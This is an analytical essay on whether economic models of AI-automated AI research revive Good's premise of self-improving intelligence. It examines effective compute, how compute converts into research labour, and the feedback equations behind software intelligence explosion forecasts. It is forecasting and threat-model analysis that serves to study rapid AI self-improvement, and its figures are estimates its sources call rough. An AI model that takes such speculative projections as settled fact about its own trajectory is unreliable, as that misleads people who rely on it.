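# Whether treating AI research output as a function of effective compute brings back the premise of self-improving intelligence

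## The two premises: self-improving intelligence and effective compute

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, until machines far exceed human ability. The term goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who based the idea on a premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work will also outdo them at designing machines, so intelligence can be used to create more intelligence.

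Recent mathematical models of AI self-improvement rarely use the word "intelligence". They treat AI as supplying a quantity of research labour, roughly as a workforce would. That quantity depends on how much computing power a developer has and how efficiently its software uses it. The product of the two is called effective compute. The models assume that research labour rises predictably with effective compute.

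Whether this assumption differs from Good's or restates it in the language of economics depends on why more effective compute matters. If it matters because it makes each system a better designer of systems, the doubts about Good's argument also apply to the economic models: whether intelligence is one thing, whether it carries over to design, and whether the gains keep coming. If it matters only because it adds more workers of unchanged skill, a modeller can leave most of those doubts aside and consider more ordinary problems, such as how many researchers can usefully work at once.

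### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His next premise was that designing machines is one of these activities. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

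Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine is a superhuman designer by definition. This conclusion depends on the word "all", since Good did not argue that intelligence and engineering skill go together. A system that far surpasses people at proofs, translation and chess but only matches them at designing AI is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so his argument does not establish what it could build.

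An explosion also needs the step to repeat. Good left this mostly implicit, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, though he did write in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. The philosopher David Chalmers made the repetition explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). After quoting Good's passage, he argues roughly that the first machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed that first machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

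But the reasoning is only similar. Good's definition guarantees that the first machine is a better designer than people, because it is better than they are at everything. The definition does not settle whether the second machine is a better designer than the first, since both far surpass people and the second is "more intelligent" in some way still to be specified. For the second machine to out-design the first, greater intelligence has to bring greater design ability as a general rule, and not merely by stipulation about one machine. Here Good needs intelligence to be something that one can apply to itself.

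Good had been close to this idea for some years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he defined learning for any organisation that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. Such an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method of modification a procedure "of type II", which the organisation can also learn to improve, "and so on". This is a modest form of self-improvement, in which the learner gets better at improving its procedure, but the definition gives no reason to expect each round to bring as much improvement as the one before.

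### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers called the missing general rule the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, so if one system is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. He called this the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it holds, a first gain of 10 per cent repeats at every generation, and 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold, the figure Chalmers used to illustrate superintelligence.

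He also set out how the thesis might fail. There might be upper limits to intelligence, and people or their first successors might already be close to them. There might also be diminishing returns. For example, a 10 per cent gain might yield a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so forth. Even after endless generations, intelligence would be only about 21 per cent above where it started, so there would be no explosion even though every machine was more intelligent than its designer. Or a more intelligent system might not be a better designer.

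Chalmers still thought the thesis was plausible. He doubted that human intelligence was close to an upper limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. He considered diminishing returns a more serious objection, perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. He replied that small differences in design capacity among people already make large differences to what they design, since Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance. This reply is rather weak. It starts from a difference in design capacity, so it offers no evidence that intelligence produces that capacity, and it compares a single step, when the worry was about what happens over many. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. He thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the reason was more likely to be that people or machines did not want to build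 the next system than that the thesis was false.

The thesis can be weaker than first stated. It only needs to hold within one class of systems, for enough generations that those systems far exceed human ability.

More important for the comparison with effective compute, the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence" either. Many people deny that intelligence is a single property, or that a measure that works for humans would carry over to machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument for any cognitive capacity G that can be compared between systems. Let G′ of a system be the highest level of G in anything that system can create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if among its successors a system that exceeds another in G by some ratio exceeds it in G′ by at least the same ratio. The compounding then works as before. Chalmers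 gave programming ability as a possible example of G. People usually care about some other capacity, H, such as the ability to do science, and H explodes along with G only if the two are correlated. Chalmers left open how strong such correlations would be in artificial systems.

Chalmers also distinguished speed from intelligence, a distinction later writers have tended to blur. For the purposes of his argument, a system that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged is no more intelligent. Faster machines could still produce what he called a speed explosion, an argument he credited to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers run on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Chalmers added in a footnote that Solomonoff had also discussed a rapidly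 growing population of artificial researchers. The older literature therefore already described ways to reach runaway progress that don't require any machine to be more intelligent than the last.

### Three conditions

Good's inference and Chalmers's analysis of it make it possible to say what a premise of self-applicable intelligence is. Such a premise treats intelligence as one quantity that determines how well its possessor can produce more of that same quantity. It has three conditions:

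1. There is a single quantity by which one can put systems in order, from less to more.
2. That quantity governs the ability to increase it, so that a system with more of it can create systems that a lesser system could not.
3. The returns do not die away, so that successive rounds of improvement carry the quantity far beyond its starting point.

Chalmers's obstacles correspond to these conditions. The objection that nothing deserves the name of intelligence denies condition 1, and Chalmers keeps the condition but drops the name by referring to a capacity G instead. If intelligence does not track design ability, condition 2 fails. Upper limits and diminishing returns violate condition 3, which can fail even when conditions 1 and 2 hold, as in the series that stops at 21 per cent.

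Condition 1 requires an ordering of intelligence, and condition 3 also requires a scale, because we can't say that gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent are shrinking without knowing what a per cent of intelligence is. Chalmers conceded that for almost any measure on which the argument works there is another, perhaps the logarithm of the first, on which it fails, and he asked for a measure close enough to ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent. Forethought illustrates the difficulty with chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of one player beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. If no scale is the natural one for chess, there is presumably none for intelligence in general, where researchers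 do not even agree on the order. Some want to measure intelligence as a weighted sum of abilities, and others, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new ones.

### Effective compute and the terms around it

Effective compute is appealing partly because it has a unit. Researchers can count the arithmetic operations a chip performs and estimate how many a given result requires. Forethought says that modelling the efficiency of AI avoids the very difficult problem of measuring its intelligence.

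In this literature, *software* means nearly everything about an AI system apart from the hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count a model's architecture, training methods, data, and scaffolding as software. Scaffolding is the set of programs around a model that let it use tools or work through long tasks. *Software efficiency*, written A, is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen relative to the reference algorithms, which are those of some chosen date. If a developer needs a tenth of the compute that the reference algorithms would need, A is 10.

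Researchers estimate A by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute it takes to reach it. Eth and Davidson report OpenAI's finding that training an image-recognition system to a constant standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, they use an estimate by the research group Epoch that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. A is therefore measurable, but with a wide margin of error, and it varies by task. For Go, the doubling time was four months.

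*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is measured relative to the algorithms of a reference date. If a developer trains a model using 10²⁶ operations and algorithms ten times as efficient as the reference ones, the run's effective compute is 10²⁷. A developer using the reference algorithms would need 10²⁷ physical operations to train an equally capable model. The absolute figure depends on the reference date. If that date were later, when algorithms had already become twice as efficient, the same run would count as 5 × 10²⁶. Ratios between runs would stay the same, so the choice of date does not affect measured growth.

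Because of this, effective compute can measure AI progress in general. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so it converts six to sixteen further factors of ten in software efficiency into six to sixteen years of progress. This conversion assumes that a factor of ten is worth the same whether it comes from better algorithms or more chips, and whether it comes early or late. Effective compute would then be a candidate for the single quantity in condition 1, and it would rank systems on a scale that intelligence never had.

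The definition of A is clearest when a new system does what an old one did with less compute. But much software progress gives systems new capabilities. Eth and Davidson cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying an existing model to hold an informative conversation, and ask how to measure that kind of progress. They think such capability improvements may well have mattered more than gains in efficiency. They count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the "cognitive output" of AI by as much as doubling efficiency would have. This puts both kinds of progress on one scale, but it assumes that an improvement in the quality of thinking can be matched by some increase in its quantity.

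There are also two kinds of efficiency to keep separate. Training efficiency concerns the compute used to make a model, and improving it lets a developer make a more capable model on the same chips. Runtime efficiency concerns the compute used to run a model, and improving it lets the same chips run more copies, or run them faster. Eth and Davidson judge that both have been doubling about every six months, so it is tempting to use one symbol for both.

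*Research labour*, L, is the amount of AI research work done, measured in human-researcher equivalents rather than the number of copies of an AI system running. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first systems able to do all of AI research need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts. Different models use different rules to convert effective compute into L.

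Better software requires experiments as well as labour, because ideas have to be tested. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test research ideas, not to train or run the final model. *Research output* is the improvement in AI software that research labour and experiments produce together.

*Full automation* is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research that humans do. Eth and Davidson call a system that can do this ASARA, for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. Before that point, AI already speeds up research, but people still have to do the remaining tasks and can slow the whole process, although they have more time for those tasks once AI does the rest. Full automation differs from Good's threshold because AI has to cover only one occupation, possibly at great expense, rather than far surpass people at everything.

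In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed. Holding chips fixed simplifies the analysis and also reflects the claim that software can improve faster than hardware. Building factories and designing chips takes years, while a better training method can run on hardware a company already has.

### The new assumption and the loop

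With these terms the new assumption fits in a sentence: the research labour that AI supplies rises predictably with effective compute.

Effective compute is part of a feedback loop. More effective compute gives more research labour, which, together with experiments, finds better software, and better software raises effective compute again without any new chips. If A in the example above goes from 10 to 20, the same 10²⁶ operations count as 2 × 10²⁷. Before full automation, people do much of the work of finding better software, so only part of the research labour comes from effective compute. After full automation, AI supplies all of the labour.

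Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that can do every task in software research, and it writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two AGIs need three months for the six and four AGIs need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows down even as the workforce grows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after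 the start. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce then grows faster than the difficulty, and it slows down when each takes more than twice as many.

The AGIs in this scenario never become more intelligent. Each writes one paper a month, and their number keeps growing, as in Solomonoff's growing population of artificial researchers. Forethought says that models based on efficiency in this way do not describe an intelligence explosion, and that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. It regards them as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

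*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the same kind of feedback in terms close to Good's. When research returns more than goes into it, the paper says, "smarter AIs recursively build smarter AIs". The models partly support this description. Once Eth and Davidson move beyond the toy model, they count capability improvements as well as efficiency, so a doubling of software can mean either twice as many researchers of the same quality or the same number of better ones. Their equation does not distinguish between the two.

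## How the models turn effective compute into research labour

If a developer's software efficiency, A, rises fourfold while its stock of chips stays the same, the developer can use the gain in two ways. On the copies route, it trains a model as capable as its present one with a quarter of the compute. That model is usually smaller and takes less compute to run, so the developer can run more copies and have more researchers, each as good as before. On the quality route, it uses as much compute for training as before and gets a better model, one that would have needed four times the compute with the old algorithms. The number of researchers stays about the same, because the new model is about as large as the old one, so measuring research labour requires deciding how many of the old researchers each new one is worth.

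A developer can split the gain between the two routes, but it can't use all of it for both. The conversion elasticity, η, is the percentage rise in research labour, L, for a one per cent rise in A, so L grows in proportion to A raised to the power η. With the fourfold gain, an η of 0.5 gives twice the labour, an η of 1 gives four times, and an η of 2 gives sixteen times. All three values occur in the literature, and one paper allows for all three.

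### From training costs to running costs

A measures the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. The compute needed to run a model may not fall at the same rate, so in the copies route, an improvement in A does not necessarily allow a proportional increase in the number of copies.

The compute needed to train a language model and the compute needed to run it both depend on its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that largely make up the model. Training takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of data, while producing each word afterwards takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters alone. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers do best to increase parameters and data in about equal proportion as training compute grows, a finding known as the Chinchilla result. In a footnote to *Preparing for the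 Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use it to work out how much a gain in training carries over to running the model.

If a fourfold gain in training efficiency lets a developer halve both the model's size and its training data without losing capability, training takes a quarter of the compute and running each copy takes half. The same chips can then run twice as many copies. Labour has doubled while A has quadrupled, so η is 0.5. With the same η, a hundredfold gain in training efficiency gives ten times as many copies, and a million-fold gain gives a thousand times as many.

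The value of 0.5 assumes that a better algorithm reduces the required model size and the required data equally. If the algorithm instead let a model a quarter of the size learn as much from the same data, training and running would each take a quarter of the compute, and η would be 1. If it let a model of the same size learn as much from a quarter of the data, training would still take a quarter of the compute, but running a copy would take as much as before, so η would be 0. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that a fourfold training gain reduces the compute needed to run a copy by a factor of two to four, which puts η between 0.5 and 1. That range leaves out gains that save mainly on data.

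Developers can also directly reduce the compute needed to run a model, by training a small model for longer than would make sense if training were the only use of compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment by Jones (2021) on a simple board game, where each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, which corresponds to an η of about 1.2. They also quote Villalobos and Atkinson, who in 2023 expected each technique of this kind to reduce running compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in training compute, or an η just under 1. So 1 is a defensible value for the copies route over a limited range. I would not extend it much further on this evidence, since a board game is very different from AI research and each technique saves only about one factor of ten.

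### Counting copies

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the plainest version of the copies route. He sets AI labour equal to the compute devoted to research multiplied by the AI's computational efficiency, assuming that the AI can already do the research as well as a person. Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec treated labour the same way decades earlier. Efficiency here means how efficiently the AI runs, so labour is proportional to it by definition and the rule needs no evidence.

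Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same rule in a model of AI research firms. They multiply the quality of a firm's algorithms by its inference compute (the compute it uses to run models) and call the product effective compute for inference. Each AI takes a fixed amount of compute to run, so the firm's AI labour grows in proportion to that product. They leave gains in AI intelligence out of the main argument. In a footnote, they add that if AI intelligence also rises without limit as effective training compute rises, explosive growth in algorithms means explosive growth in intelligence too, but their result about labour doesn't need that assumption.

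The difficulty comes in choosing numbers for the models. Whitfill and Wu take their notion of effective compute from Ho and colleagues, whose widely used estimate of algorithmic progress concerns the compute needed for training. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that running efficiency maps most directly onto the size of an automated workforce, while existing estimates of the returns to AI research use training efficiency. They add that nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures. The difference could be large. If training efficiency doubles every eight months and η is 0.5, the workforce doubles every sixteen months, so treating the two efficiencies as the same would double the workforce's estimated growth rate.

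Prices avoid this problem because they reflect running costs directly. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Cottier and colleagues that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as large a workforce of the same quality after about eight months to a little over two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, though, which would not help a developer with a fixed stock of chips.

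Chan and colleagues also estimate the workforce's initial size. They reckon that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a margin of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that running AI as good as an expert will take about as much compute as running today's models. If expert work takes thousands of times as much compute, a possibility Eth and Davidson considered, the same chips would support only thousands of researchers. Such an error would change the initial size of the workforce but not η.

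### The 25-fold estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the copies route to estimate how fast AI research labour would grow once it matched human research labour, if current trends continued. Physical training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. They assume that each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of a given capability (η = 1), so that requirement falls tenfold a year. Compute for inference also grows about 2.5-fold a year. On these assumptions, a developer could run 25 times (10 × 2.5) as many AI researchers of the same quality after a year.

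Their evidence for the tenfold fall is again a price. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a small model that scored better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, cost about $0.04 per million tokens. This is a 500-fold drop, which they put at about tenfold a year. That rate fits an η of 1, but prices reflect profit margins and hardware costs as well as software, and a small model that does well on one test may fall further behind on research. With the η of 0.5 in their footnote on the Chinchilla result, running costs would fall only about 3.2-fold a year, and the workforce would grow 8-fold instead of 25-fold.

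The estimate also includes a great deal of new hardware. If the stock of chips is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, inference compute and physical training compute stop growing, which leaves only the threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The number of AI researchers would then triple each year if η is 1, and grow about 1.7 times if η is 0.5, before any speed-up from AI itself. Even 1.7 times a year is far above the growth of human research labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at 4 per cent a year at most. Their broad claim that AI labour would soon far exceed human labour therefore still holds with a smaller η, although the figure of 25 does not.

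They think 25 is too low, for reasons that concern the quality route. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, might add another factor of three and bring the total to 75. A developer could also run fewer but smarter models if those did more for research. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, they argue, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. They also mention the chess game that Garry Kasparov won in 1999 against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. These examples make it plausible that quality can outweigh numbers. They are weak evidence about η, because we can't infer from either how much effective compute it takes to get from an ordinary researcher to an exceptional one. Citation counts, the most obvious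 measure of research productivity, probably also exaggerate the differences, since researchers attract citations partly by being well known.

### Counting one better researcher as several

Eth and Davidson account for quality by measuring software in units of cognitive output. Davidson and Houlden adopt this unit and write labour as L = dS, where S is the level of software and d is a constant. This proportionality follows from the unit and is not an empirical claim, because S doubles whenever an improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of copies. The equation applies only after full automation. Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023 also covered partial automation, hardware research and rising spending on compute.

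The empirical question is now the value of η, defined here as the number of doublings of S that come with each doubling of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of parallel copies would be as useful as training a model with twice the effective compute. They report estimates of about 1.7 from small-scale machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2, so a model with twice the effective compute counts as four copies of its predecessor. This choice shortens their doubling time for software from six months to three and doubles their estimate of r, the returns to software research.

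The support for a value of 2 is thin. Small experiments may not carry over to frontier models, and studies of people don't involve effective compute, so using them requires assuming how much human ability corresponds to a doubling of effective compute. Davidson and Houlden call this translation speculative, and in an appendix they check their result without it by counting only running efficiency. There the Chinchilla arithmetic lowers η to between 0.5 and 1. They then add back savings that don't come from better training, such as distilling a large model into a smaller one, storing parameters at lower precision, and sending easy tasks to small models. These savings can close part of the gap by allowing more copies to run, without making any researcher better.

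Speed can make up another part. In the simple model that Davidson and Houlden use to estimate the first effects of automation, thirty times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while researchers who think thirty times as fast speed it up 5.5-fold. Speed helps more because people or AIs working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, while a faster researcher does not. To match the thirtyfold gain in speed with numbers alone, a developer would need about 290 times as many copies. By the same arithmetic, if a developer halved running costs and could turn the whole saving into speed, the gain would equal that from 3.2 times as many copies. A fourfold training gain would then have an η of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. The extra speed would not make the researchers more intelligent in Chalmers's sense, since he treated speed separately.

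Davidson and Houlden cite a forecast by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The thousand-fold increase in copies alone corresponds to an η of 0.5. With the extra speed, converted as above, the copies provide about 10,000 times the labour. For η to be 1 over the whole range, their greater capability must multiply that labour by a further 100, and for η to be 2, by a further 100 million.

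Whether a hundred million is absurd depends on how much one thinks an outstanding researcher is worth. Davidson and Houlden suppose that, after this million-fold increase, the AI researchers would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. If each gap multiplies a researcher's worth by 30, three gaps multiply it by 27,000, and η comes to about 1.4. For η to reach 2, each gap has to multiply it by more than 400. That is within the "hundreds of times" that MacAskill and Moorhouse report for some fields, but it assumes that the most extreme human differences repeat three times beyond the human range. A value of 2 may be right for the next doubling of effective compute but a poor estimate for the next twenty doublings.

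Chan and colleagues treat the quality route more cautiously, as a separate case in which all software improvements go into more capable systems. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with the gain in training efficiency. This makes η equal to 1, so a model trained with four times the effective compute does the work of four predecessors, twice what the Chinchilla arithmetic gives on the copies route. They call the assumption "potentially questionable" and offer no measurement for it. They also think the true value could be higher, because a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

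The model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is harder to classify. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, groups it with the models of Eth and Davidson and of Davidson and Houlden, because all three measure research in a single unit of efficiency. But the forecasts for *AI 2027* also use milestones that mark qualitative differences in ability. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecasts have AI progress speeding up 5-fold with a "superhuman coder" and 417-fold with a "superhuman AI researcher", which would match the best human researchers in ability. Much of that difference presumably comes from better judgement about what to work on. η can't be calculated from these milestones, because the step from one to the next doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of effective compute.

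The table gives η for a gain in training efficiency, with chips fixed.

| Model | Route | Conversion rule | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's equation | Copies | Labour = compute × running efficiency | 1 if running costs fall as fast as training costs; 0.5 if model and data shrink equally |
| Whitfill and Wu | Copies | Labour is proportional to algorithm quality × inference compute | As above |
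| Chan and colleagues, efficiency case | Copies | Labour is proportional to running efficiency | As above |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 25-fold estimate | Copies | Twice the effective training compute halves running costs | 1 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, footnote | Copies | Four times the effective training compute halves running costs | 0.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, appendix | Copies | A fourfold training gain cuts running costs twofold to fourfold | 0.5 to 1 |
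| Davidson and Houlden, main estimate | Quality | Twice the effective compute is worth four times the copies | 2 (evidence: 1.7 to 2.5) |
| Chan and colleagues, capability case | Quality | Labour rises linearly with training efficiency | 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | Both | An improvement counts for as many copies as it is worth | 1 by definition, with software measured in labour |

### When no number of copies is enough

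All of these rules put weak and strong researchers on one scale. Tadepalli objects that if research labour is a single quantity, enough weak researchers must equal any strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore splits the conversion into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on tasks that AI can do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one makes up only partly for a lack of another. More AI copies help with the automated tasks until the human tasks limit research. In Tadepalli's calibration, unlimited copies would raise research capacity only about sixfold if AI could do half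 the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine tenths. Raising capability alone also has a limit, because developers would spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and research capacity can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour.

Tadepalli's model also has an elasticity of efficiency, which he too calls η, but he can't estimate it on its own because his level of technology has no natural unit. Eth and Davidson were likewise free to choose a unit for software, and they set the elasticity to 1 by measuring software in labour. When A is measured by the compute that training requires, η is an empirical property of AI systems, and researchers' estimates of it could in principle be wrong.

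His objection affects the two routes differently. On the copies route, after full automation, every copy is as good as the human researchers it replaces, so the modeller only has to count copies and never has to compare a student with Radford. Before full automation, the tasks that AI can't do limit what extra copies add. On the quality route, the modeller has to compare researchers of different ability at every step, to work out how many Radfords a researcher better than Radford is worth. If the better researcher can do something that no number of Radfords could, there is no such number, and any finite η understates what the improvement adds.

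## The feedback equation and how far it depends on the conversion

The size of η matters because research labour goes back into improving software, so a small difference in the conversion compounds. Most of the models describe this feedback with a law of idea production that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in a whole economy. With A for software efficiency and L for research labour, the law is

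dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

Researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work and have to coordinate, and the exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for this. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52 per cent (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52). The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a β of 0.5, a team of fixed size improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, once A has quadrupled.

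A fixed team therefore makes slower and slower progress. In Jones's economy, growth continues because the population grows too. After full automation, the workforce of AI researchers grows because the software improves. Ord's paper for Forethought adds this to the law by setting L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research. The result is

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, only A changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate rises over time if the exponent on A is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. This means the labour that comes with better software has to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next improvement.

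### Adding the conversion elasticity

L = C × A is the case of L = C × A^η in which η is 1. In the general form, the exponent on A is 1 + λη − β, and growth accelerates only if η is greater than β/λ. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so the threshold for η is 1/r. If r is 2, growth can accelerate with any η above 0.5, but if r is 0.5, η must be above 2.

This extra exponent is an addition to the published equation. Neither Ord nor Davidson and Houlden include it, though Tadepalli's elasticity of efficiency plays a similar role in a model that measures technology differently. Here r always means the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, his r is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can be far apart elsewhere. If β were 0.2, his r would be 1.4 and the ratio would be 3.

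If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the threshold for η is 0.83. When A doubles, further improvements become harder to find, which alone cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. If η is 1, labour also doubles, which alone raises the growth rate by 52 per cent, and the two effects together make growth about 7 per cent faster. If η is 0.5, labour rises by 41 per cent and growth ends up 13 per cent slower. If η is 1.5, labour rises 2.8-fold and growth ends up 32 per cent faster.

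Over many doublings these differences become very large. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in A takes, in time units where the initial growth rate is 1. At a constant growth rate, the same gain would take 6.9 units.

| η | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain (initial rate = 1; λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | Time taken, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Time taken, λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
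| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 126 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

To convert this to calendar time, suppose that training efficiency doubles every eight months before full automation and that automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast, the median guess of Davidson and Houlden. A then doubles in the first month, and one unit of time is about six weeks. The thousandfold gain takes about 21 months if η is 0.5, seven months if η is 1, and three and a half months if η is 1.5. In the slowest case, A still grows a lot, roughly as the fifth power of time, but its growth rate keeps falling.

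The conversion therefore affects the result as much as r does. For a given β, the result depends only on the product of η and r, so halving either has the same effect. Yet this literature gives r a probability distribution and discusses it at length, while the value of η often follows from the choice of unit.

The last column of the table uses the values of Davidson and Houlden. They include a separate exponent of 0.5 for the share of software progress that comes from labour rather than experiments, which reduces the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3. Their β is 0.25. The ratio is still 1.2, so the threshold of η for accelerating growth is the same, but the labour exponent and β are both half as large, so growth speeds up or slows down more gently.

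### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r from periods of steady growth. If A and L both grow at constant rates, A grows r times as fast as L under the law, so dividing A's growth rate by L's gives r. This method gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their individual values. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence about its value.

They start with the data from computer vision, which they consider the best. Epoch estimated that training efficiency in that field doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. If r is 1.4, the threshold for η is 0.71. More copies of the same AI would then be enough for acceleration if running efficiency improved as fast as training efficiency (η = 1), but not if it improved only as fast as the Chinchilla arithmetic implies (η = 0.5).

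Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch made further estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers to measure research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were wide and, taken together, extended from below 1 to above it.

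Papers are a poor measure of input, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision research behind it. Ho and Whitfill's measure of output is no better, because they had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

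They also tried a second measure of input, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85 (both continuously compounded), while training efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, combined input grows at about 1.15 a year and r is about 0.96. The threshold for η is then 1.05, so a workforce that grew only as fast as training efficiency would fall just short of it. This estimate leaves out research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would raise r. The estimate also covers a period when experiment compute was growing quickly, and they calculate that holding compute fixed would cut the returns to about a third.

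Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

- They double it to 2.8, because they count a model with twice the effective compute as four copies of its predecessor.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding.
- They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger amounts of hardware to invent algorithms for. They base the size of this step on OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, against Epoch's nine.
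- They lower it to 1.2 because some of the easier improvements will already have gone by the time AI can do all the research.

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. They describe these numbers as rough, and most of the steps are judgements rather than measurements.

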